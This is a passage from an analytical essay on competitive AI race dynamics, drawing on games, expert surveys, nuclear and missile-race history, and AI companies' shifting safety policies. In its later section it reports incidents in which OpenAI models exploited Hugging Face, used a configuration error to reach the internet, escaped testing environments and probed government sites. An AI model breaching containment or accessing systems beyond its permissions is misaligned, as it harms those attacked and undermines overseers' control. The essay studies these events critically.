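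Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma better support the finding about reckless rivals. Participants in those games mostly copy the other player's last move, and their general taste for risk is a poor predictor of whether they cooperate. Fernández Domingos and Han found much the same in a laboratory race, so their result is more credible than an exploratory analysis alone would make it. It is also moderately hopeful, because people who copy recklessness will often copy care too.

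### Intelligence Rising

In a strategy game, players face choices closer to those of governments and companies, but researchers give up most of their control over the conditions. The best-documented game about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of an unstructured role-play exercise in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version tried at more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 people. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in all, or between four and five hours each.

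In the standard version, two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play multinational technology companies, such as Google and Baidu. Every turn, each team divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", a chart showing which discoveries lead to which others and what applications they allow. It also chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's research. Each team commits to its choices before learning what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out the results, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

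According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, racing repeatedly destabilised the simulated worlds in these games. International agreements often emerged but were hard to maintain. Companies and governments struggled to align their interests, cybersecurity was often critical, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

The game's rules help produce some of these patterns. The game puts every team in conditions resembling a race from the start, so it cannot show whether states and companies would choose to enter one. The designers drew the technology tree, so the rapid progress that players experience partly reflects the designers' assumptions. A team that has two policy actions and uses one on a safety agreement has only one left for everything else. Teams also choose in secret, so a team that signs an agreement has to act before it can see whether the others are honouring it,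 which would strain any agreement.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as primarily educational, and one of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. A facilitator who hopes players will learn about these risks also decides what happens after each move. The findings come from a structured interview in which three senior facilitators reflected on the games. People who have watched dozens of games will notice things an outsider would miss, but they are also likely to remember the dramatic games best.

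Players also have little reason to be cautious, because releasing a dangerous system in an afternoon's exercise harms nobody and gives them an interesting story. Any recklessness may therefore be due as much to the setting as to the race. A fairer test would give some groups the same technology tree without any rivals, or reliable information that their rivals had stopped, and compare how often these groups and the racing groups delayed a release.

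The agreements are better evidence because the rules don't require players to negotiate. Teams start out as competitors and can do almost anything with their scarce policy actions, yet they often use some of them to cooperate. This counts against the view that a race, once under way, leaves no room for bargaining. But it shows only that cooperation occurs to people and seems worth trying. The agreements later ran into trouble, and real ones might too after they are signed.

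### What 272 experts expect

Another approach is to survey experts. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. This is meant to let them learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most famous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds.

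The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and on most questions the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts gave one set of estimates assuming that companies and governments would continue as they were, and another assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks.

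"Competitive dynamics", the survey's name for AI racing, came out level with the most severe risks:

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous AI capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| **Concentration of power** | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

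The order of the risks means little, since the uncertainty around each estimate is far larger than the gaps between them. In the last column, the experts thought modest measures could cut the danger from racing by more than half, but they were less hopeful about the concentration of power. The estimate for concentration of power started higher but fell less, so the contrast cannot be explained by Saeri and colleagues' point that risks with higher starting values have more room to fall. The survey did not clearly define these "pragmatic measures", so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

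Taken at face value, this is awkward for a critic like Leo XIV, who wants to end both the race and the monopolies. The experts seem to think the race is easier to fix than the monopolies. But they rated the two as separate risks, and the survey did not cover whether a desire for power drives the race.

Specialists were also more worried about racing than the panel as a whole. Only 68 of the 272 panel members claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and the severity ratings come from such specialists. When the whole panel chose their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24%, and competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Specialists may understand the danger better, or they may have specialised in it because it already worried them.

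For almost every risk, the experts assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. They rated providers of chips, cloud computing and data among the least vulnerable and gave them comparatively little responsibility. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard, because those who could prevent the harm would not suffer most of it. They also worry that competition could weaken both responsible groups by penalising careful developers and tempting developers to lobby governments for weaker rules.

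### Where the experts disagreed

The written comments show more disagreement than the averages do. One expert thought the industry could cool the race with "very easy things", such as a jointly owned insurance company through which developers could set minimum standards and police one another. The expert reasoned that no developer would want the public backlash from an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, but was less confident about rivalry between countries. Another expected companies to release models even when they knew serious harm was probable, as car and chemical makers had done.

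The experts also disagreed about responsibility. One thought governments were even more responsible than companies, because protecting the public is a government's job. Another, writing about discrimination, compared general-purpose AI to a knife and held users more responsible than developers, since a manufacturer held responsible for every stabbing would end up selling blunt knives. Saeri and colleagues regard such disagreements as largely about values, so better data would not settle them.

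The experts also interpreted racing differently in their ratings. One counted a teenager's death by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, reasoning that competition pushes companies to keep users talking. Another revised an earlier answer after deciding that many severe scenarios, including those involving AI that improves itself, could be traced back to competition. This view is reasonable, but it means that the same catastrophe could count under racing, dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the percentages cannot simply be added together.

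### How much weight the ratings can bear

The survey is poor evidence that racing causes risk, because its definition of competitive dynamics already includes that claim. It defined them as rapid development for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". An expert who believed that competition keeps developers careful had no obvious way to say so except by giving a low severity rating. The ratings do provide an estimate of how bad the consequences would be if the usual account of racing is right.

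A 16.6% chance of catastrophe within five years may also be less bad than it sounds. Deaths were only one of ten kinds of harm, and $100 billion is not a very high threshold for a technology that affects the whole economy. One expert, commenting on unemployment, noted that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would together lose that much in one year out of work, even if AI was good for society overall. Another expert using the same scale may have been thinking of mass deaths.

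Specialists in a danger also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which estimates of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those tournaments used a far higher threshold for catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million, which must account for some of the difference. They describe their own results as broadly consistent with public forecasting sites "within an order of magnitude". With that much leeway, the true figure for racing could be under 2%, which would still be alarming.

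The panel was not a neutral sample either. Some of the experts volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore it. The panel also overlaps with the other research described here. Saeri co-wrote the Intelligence Rising paper, and Han, who helped conceive the race experiment, is among the many co-authors of the Delphi study. Agreement among the three therefore partly reflects the views of a small research community that already takes racing seriously.

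Perhaps more importantly, few of the experts were in a position to race. Of those who named an employer, nine worked for a frontier AI company and twelve for a government. Only 17 of those who gave a region were in Asia, so Chinese views of the race could not have influenced the result much.

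## Lessons drawn from earlier arms and technology races

Hardly anyone in those experiments and surveys had taken part in a real arms race. Historians have studied people who had, often using documents that were secret at the time.

### The atomic bomb

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would build one first. *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, an essay on mistaken races, puts the project's peak annual cost at 0.4% of American GDP.

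The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. According to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015), the United States and Germany were in similar positions until 1942. In June of that year the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had seen no intelligence on the German programme. He assumed that German physicists were as clever as his colleagues and had noticed the same possibilities. He was right, but the Germans had judged the job to be harder. At about the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and that nobody else was likely to manage it either.

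From then on only one side was racing, and the Allies took more than two years to be sure of that. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, answered that the Allies could not rely on negative evidence while real doubts remained. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves still seems to have had some doubts until the following spring.

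Groves's standard of proof is the most troubling part of the story. Nobody can prove that a rival has no hidden programme, so a government that insists on such proof will almost never stop. In the stag hunt described earlier, Groves would have held back only if he was virtually certain that the other side had done the same. That was defensible with Hitler as the rival, but it would be much harder to defend as a general rule.

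One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, did leave Los Alamos when the German threat faded. He had already been shocked in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that before he left, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He refuted it easily, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

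Rotblat says the colleagues who shared his worries stayed on the project mostly because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. In his view, most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. He was recalling other people's motives forty years later, and Wellerstein notes that historians have suggested further reasons for Rotblat's own departure. But the dates support his main point, that the project continued after its original reason was gone. It began out of fear of a German bomb, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

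It is harder to say whether the race made the work less safe. The physicists took the time to calculate whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. In Germany, Werner Heisenberg could not rule it out, which the essay on mistaken races lists among the reasons for not going ahead. But the army neither warned nor evacuated the people living downwind of the first test. Fear of a German bomb cannot have been the reason, since Germany was already out of the war. Secrecy and the war with Japan are better explanations.

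The same essay suggests that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since a government at peace would have struggled to justify the expense. The project very likely sped up their development, but the figure of a decade is a guess, because physicists everywhere had known about fission since 1939 and Stalin would have had his own reasons to pursue a bomb.

### The missile gap

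The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Many Americans concluded that the United States was falling dangerously behind. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* and a declassified intelligence history from the U.S. Department of Defense give the official estimates of Soviet missiles, which were far higher than the number that existed.

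| Source and date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected |
|---|---|
| **Air Force, late 1957** | 500 in 1960 |
| **CIA, late 1957** | 100 in 1960 |
| **National estimate, 1959** | 35 in mid-1960, 140 to 200 in mid-1961 |
| **CIA, early 1960** | 36 at the end of 1960, 100 in mid-1961 |
| **Actually deployed** | 2 at the end of 1960, 4 in 1961 |

The United States had about forty ICBMs by 1961, and it never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, blame the mistaken belief in a gap on Soviet secrecy and boasting, poor sources, biased analysis and the real success of Soviet tests. Analysts also made the elementary error of comparing the number of missiles the Soviets *could* build with the number the Americans planned to build. The Defense Department didn't start reporting what the Soviets would probably do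 until January 1960.

Contrary evidence appeared soon afterwards, in April 1960, when a group of analysts reported that they could find only one operational Soviet ICBM site. A declassified CIA essay (1975) dates the end of the dispute to late 1961, when evidence from spies, intercepted communications and photographs settled it.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later wrote that the figure of four missiles disproved the premise of his work. The Soviets could have built many more and had chosen not to, so he doubted that they were planning world conquest. His conclusion goes a little far, because the first Soviet ICBM was huge and took hours to prepare for launch, and Nikita Khrushchev may have been waiting for a better one. Even so, the Americans were certainly wrong to think that he was racing them to build missiles and winning.

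The inflated estimates helped the Air Force argue for more missiles and helped the Democrats attack a Republican administration. In October 1960 John F. Kennedy told television viewers that the Soviets were going to be ahead in the early 1960s. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the claim, sometimes made by Kennedy's defenders, that nobody told him the truth until he was president. A study quoted by the Arms Control Association found that he chose to believe the Air Force's numbers over those he heard from the administration. Once Kennedy was in office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him the gap was a harmful "myth", according to a secret recording published in JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

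Air Force officers who spent their careers preparing for a Soviet attack could sincerely expect one and also benefit from saying so, which makes their fear hard to separate from their ambition, even with the archives open. Khrushchev's motive is clearer. He bragged that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. They did, and responded by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes.

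*The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report* estimates that the scare brought ICBMs forward by around five years. Its own chronology weakens that estimate, because the United States had already tried and failed to fly an ICBM in June 1957, before either Soviet success, so the American programme did not begin with the scare. More plausibly, the scare made the build-up larger and faster. The United States also continued the build-up after its government knew there was no gap, going on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

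Fear of a surprise attack also led the Air Force to accept more danger by keeping some armed bombers in the air, so that Soviet missiles could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961, one of these bombers broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs near Goldsboro, neither of which exploded. This is a fairly clear case of a state putting its own citizens at risk because it overestimated a rival.

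Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals too. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) noted that after the missile gap, American analysts underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the roughly three years the scare lasted. American experts had also expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took them four years. A government that halved every alarming estimate would have been wrong in both cases.

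### Limits that each side could check

The first plans for controlling nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but Stalin did not trust the Americans, and the Americans would not give up their bombs before controls were in place. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their main nuclear forces until 1972.

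By 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles, so neither had to trust the other's word. The spy planes and satellites that had ended fears of a missile gap could also photograph silos, and that year each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Restraint was also less risky because each side had more than enough weapons to destroy the other. The arms control treaties were not the only reason the race slowed, since by Wohlstetter's account American spending on strategic weapons had been falling since 1961.

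The agreement worked best on what could be photographed. It capped missile launchers but not warheads, so both countries kept adding warheads by fitting several to each missile. In 1987 they went further and agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles, almost 2,700 in total, with inspectors on site.

The Soviet government cheated on at least two agreements, with very different results. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States protested for years, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down, so the treaty survived.

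The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, had no inspectors, and satellites were little help because a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were ahead and would cheat as well. In fact President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks. So the restraint was real, but Nixon had no way to prove it. (Officials who want to cheat also have an obvious reason to say they expected others to, so fear may not be the whole explanation.)

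Secrecy made the Soviet biological weapons programme more dangerous to Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

### Whether arms races cause wars

The naval race between Britain and Germany preceded the First World War, but the Cold War arms race did not end in a war between the superpowers. Scholars disagree about which race is the better guide. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 serious disputes that followed an arms race had escalated to war, compared with 3 of 71 other disputes. Critics objected that he had counted many pairs of countries in the two world wars as separate cases. Paul Diehl, who measured military build-ups differently, found in 1983 that only a quarter of the disputes that followed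 a build-up led to war, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his sample had begun without a build-up.

Even a strong correlation between arms races and war would leave the cause uncertain. In the security dilemma, weapons create the fear that leads to war. But states also arm because they already expect a war, and a country that fails to arm may invite an attack. Britain rearmed in the 1930s because of Hitler, and failing to do so would hardly have made him more peaceful. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains a similar debate about AI, over whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before AGI arrives.

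Wallace also offered a test for an arms race. He thought defence budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 per cent a year in real terms, but by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes as much as 25, during an arms race. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies this test to military AI and concludes that it does not qualify as an arms race. That is a fair point about armed forces, but it has little bearing on OpenAI or Google, whose spending on data centres does not appear in any defence budget.

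### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The closest parallel between the missile race and the AI race is psychological. At RAND during the missile gap, Ellsberg and his colleagues worked seventy-hour weeks on secret studies, convinced that they understood the danger better than Congress or the president did. He and another young analyst didn't join the pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it. *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report* describes people in AI safety who give the same reason for not saving. Such people may be right about the danger, as Ellsberg partly was, but a group like that can easily stop asking whether its rival is really racing.

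The nuclear cases probably make AI look easier to stop than it is, because the economics are different. The Manhattan Project had one customer, the US government, and President Roosevelt or Truman could have ended it with an order. Private companies build frontier AI and sell it to millions of people. If every Chinese laboratory closed, the American companies would still compete with one another for those customers.

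AI is also easier to copy than nuclear weapons were. Soviet spies stole a great deal from Los Alamos, yet the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium, and its first test came four years after the American one. Someone who steals a trained AI model needs only the chips to run it. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that knowledge about AI spreads so quickly that whoever races ahead ends up helping the rivals behind. This weakens the case for racing, but it also weakens any agreement that depends on keeping the technology in a few hands. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium because they are scarce, physical and hard to make, so current verification proposals concentrate on them. A better algorithm has no such physical ingredient, and inspecting for one would be more like checking a vaccine plant for weapons work than counting missile silos.

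Arbel and Tokson say that AI competition has no finish line. The Manhattan Project had one, which was a working bomb. The missile race that followed was open-ended, like AI competition, and it lasted long enough for the United States and the Soviet Union to learn how to negotiate.

The biggest difference from earlier races is that AI may be hard to control. Of the three risks that Rendall and colleagues describe, this is the only one they consider new. A nuclear warhead has no goals, and the United States could safely own the only ones in the world, but a country with the only superintelligence might not be safe. This is part of what Katzke and Futerman call the Manhattan Trap. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk is a closer precedent than the bomb because it escaped and killed people living near the facility that made it, although it did not try to escape, as an AI might.

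### The warning about race language

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talking about AI as a race could be dangerous whether or not a race existed. It could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governments to treat one another as enemies. They wanted researchers to describe AI in terms that favoured cooperation. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

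The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) criticizes current claims of arms races in space, cyberspace, hypersonic weapons and AI, though it acknowledges that China and Russia pose real threats. Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race but thinks that believing in one could lead militaries to field systems they have not properly tested.

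One reply is that the wording matters less than the policies people use it to defend. Abiri leaves aside whether the race metaphor is apt, and thinks deregulation would not make a country safer even if there were a race. This approach is useful because criticizing the metaphor will not persuade a politician who is certain that China is racing.

A more critical reply is that avoiding the word "race" does nothing about a rival who really is racing. Soviet scientists kept working on anthrax weapons long after Nixon had renounced them. Public language also did not cause the most expensive of these mistakes, the belief that Germany was ahead in building an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project was secret, and Compton came to that belief without hearing slogans. Speeches and newspaper stories did much, however, to spread the mistaken belief in a missile gap. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice would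 therefore have been more useful in 1960 than in 1942, when the Allies mainly needed better intelligence.

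## How AI companies have behaved under competition

AI companies keep most of their test records private, so the evidence about their conduct comes mainly from the policies they publish, what they announce after accidents, and people who talk to reporters. Nobody can search their laboratories the way the Allies could search German ones after World War II to find out what their rival had been doing.

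### Less time to test

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It seemed to threaten Google's search business, and Google reacted within weeks. The New York Times reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in January that the company planned to hurry new products through ethics review and "recalibrate" how much risk it would take. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Bloomberg later reported that an employee who tried Bard before its launch had called it "a pathological liar", and that the manager in charge of reviewing AI products had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority.

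This is one of the clearest cases of race dynamics on the public record. Google had demonstrated a similar chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public, and its behavior changed sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Google also learned from that release that millions of people would use a chatbot that made things up, and would mostly forgive it. Having held back for fear of embarrassment, Google could reasonably conclude that it had been too careful. The main danger was wrong answers, so the episode is weak evidence of how Google would treat a model that could help someone make a weapon.

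OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch ahead of Google. The Washington Post reported that staff had to squeeze the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

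In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, when it had once given them months. GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023, and one tester said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, says the company needed tests that could keep up because new training methods let it improve its models more often.

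That reason is partly convincing. Each of six small upgrades needs less testing than one large upgrade would. Testing more often can also make the tests worse. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations. So the number of days is a rough measure of care. But automated tests mostly check for known dangers, and they are a poor substitute for the two months it took to find unexpected ones in GPT-4.

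### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Reporters had to piece those episodes together from unnamed sources, but the companies' own rules are easier to examine. A frontier safety policy sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it does if a model proves dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

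OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, let the company deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version added that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must publicly admit making it. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove that it is.

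OpenAI's reason for the clause is that a rival's careless release raises the danger for everybody and makes OpenAI's own safeguards less effective at reducing it. If a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model, a refusal from ChatGPT prevents less harm. A strength of the clause is that OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival did before relaxing anything, so the false beliefs about competitors that worried Askell and colleagues should not be enough to trigger it.

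The weak point is the word "meaningfully". Suppose a careless release creates a 5% yearly chance of disaster, and each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each company could decide that its own half point isn't meaningful, but ten of them would double the risk. The last condition doesn't help much either. It compares OpenAI only with the developer that caused the problem, so the least careful company in the field would set the minimum level of safeguards.

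Anthropic made a stronger promise and retreated further from it. Its original policy of September 2023 required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the 2024 version as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The new policy, in force since 24 February 2026, makes recommendations for the whole industry at each level of danger, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

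The old promise was less absolute than its reputation. The 2023 version allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. A footnote in the 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI's April 2025 clause closely resembles that footnote. Still, the old policy required a pause by default, with an exception for careless rivals, while the new one promises a delay only in particular circumstances.

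| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **A rival is careless** | May relax its safeguards, on three conditions | No promise to pause |
| **All close rivals are careful** | Keeps its own safeguards | Matches or exceeds theirs, delaying if it has to |
| **The company is clearly ahead** | Keeps its own safeguards | Must argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying for as long as it keeps a significant lead |

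Anthropic's entries in the last two rows apply to models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company is offering to cooperate if others do, which is the sensible strategy in a stag hunt. But the offer applies only if there is strong evidence that *every* close competitor is careful. If there were five, and each had an 80% chance of showing this, the promise would apply about a third of the time. Clear evidence of a lead will also be scarce while the best models score within a few points of one another. The revision Anthropic adopted in July kept the appendix containing these commitments.

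Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

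Anthropic's policy says that the situation in which a lone pause would leave the world less safe "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore weakened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, while OpenAI's clause at least applies only after a rival has acted.

Anthropic also had reasons besides competition for dropping its old rules. It found that listing specific safeguards in advance was too rigid, and that it could not yet say which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. A company with no rivals might have dropped the old rules for these reasons too, but it would have had no reason to make the new ones depend on competitors.

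Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the change conceded that people had easily come to see the old policy as binding on Anthropic, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that when he complained about the company pushing capabilities forward, employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He still prefers an open retreat to a quiet one just before a release.

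Anthropic's new policy makes it harder for the company to use rivals as an excuse. If it thinks the danger from AI is high across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by what others are doing, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in a risk report. When that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These are real checks, but no member of the board or the trust works for the public.

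### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI stopped training its best models more than once in 2026, even though it had close rivals. This suggests that competition does not simply drive safety standards down.

| When | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| **July** | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | One of its models had exploited Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
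| **Announced 18 August** | Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and put its largest planned run on hold | The same incident, and signs that its next model, Astra, was a dangerously good hacker |
| **20 September to 1 October** | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access |
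| **28 September** | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research from these measures, and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026). Customers pay for persistence, so OpenAI was giving up a selling point. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company had added since July. Requiring stronger evidence slows releases but gives the company more confidence to proceed, according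 to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

OpenAI's two timed pauses add up to about 25 days. On 7 August, the company told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and was selling the model by 11 September. OpenAI's framework said the company would halt further development at this level until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI stopped many Astra workloads but let those that met its new security standards continue. This is consistent with the framework, because OpenAI both writes the standards and decides when it has met them.

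OpenAI also kept selling other models while it withheld the stronger GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Safety* page lists documents for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. By 18 November, it had published safety ratings for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A delay of around seven weeks is real restraint in such a close race, but OpenAI was still competing.

OpenAI's explanations concern accidents and capabilities, and none mentions that rivals had slowed down. OpenAI was also under other pressures. In June the Trump administration had asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due at the White House, while industry leaders were calling for a general slowdown. It was also short of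 chips. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing a training run can free chips for paying customers, so a pause can cost less than it appears to.

The second pause shows how hard it is to separate these causes. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story from 27 September, says the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, which suggests a reaction to bad publicity. OpenAI later said the pause had begun on 20 September, five days before the disclosure, because of the research model that had reached the internet. If the later account is right, publicity may explain the announcement but not the pause.

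The incidents also threatened OpenAI, because a company whose model breaks into other people's computers can be sued. California sued on 18 November over at least 80 escapes from testing environments. OpenAI also acted only after something went wrong. In August it conceded that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. A less hurried company might have monitored all of them before July, though it might equally have missed the danger.

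OpenAI has since promised more. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". Neither document makes these measures depend on what rivals do, whereas Anthropic moved toward such a condition in February.

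### What the people inside say

Employees can describe company behavior that written policies leave out. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the pledge. Fortune later reported that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

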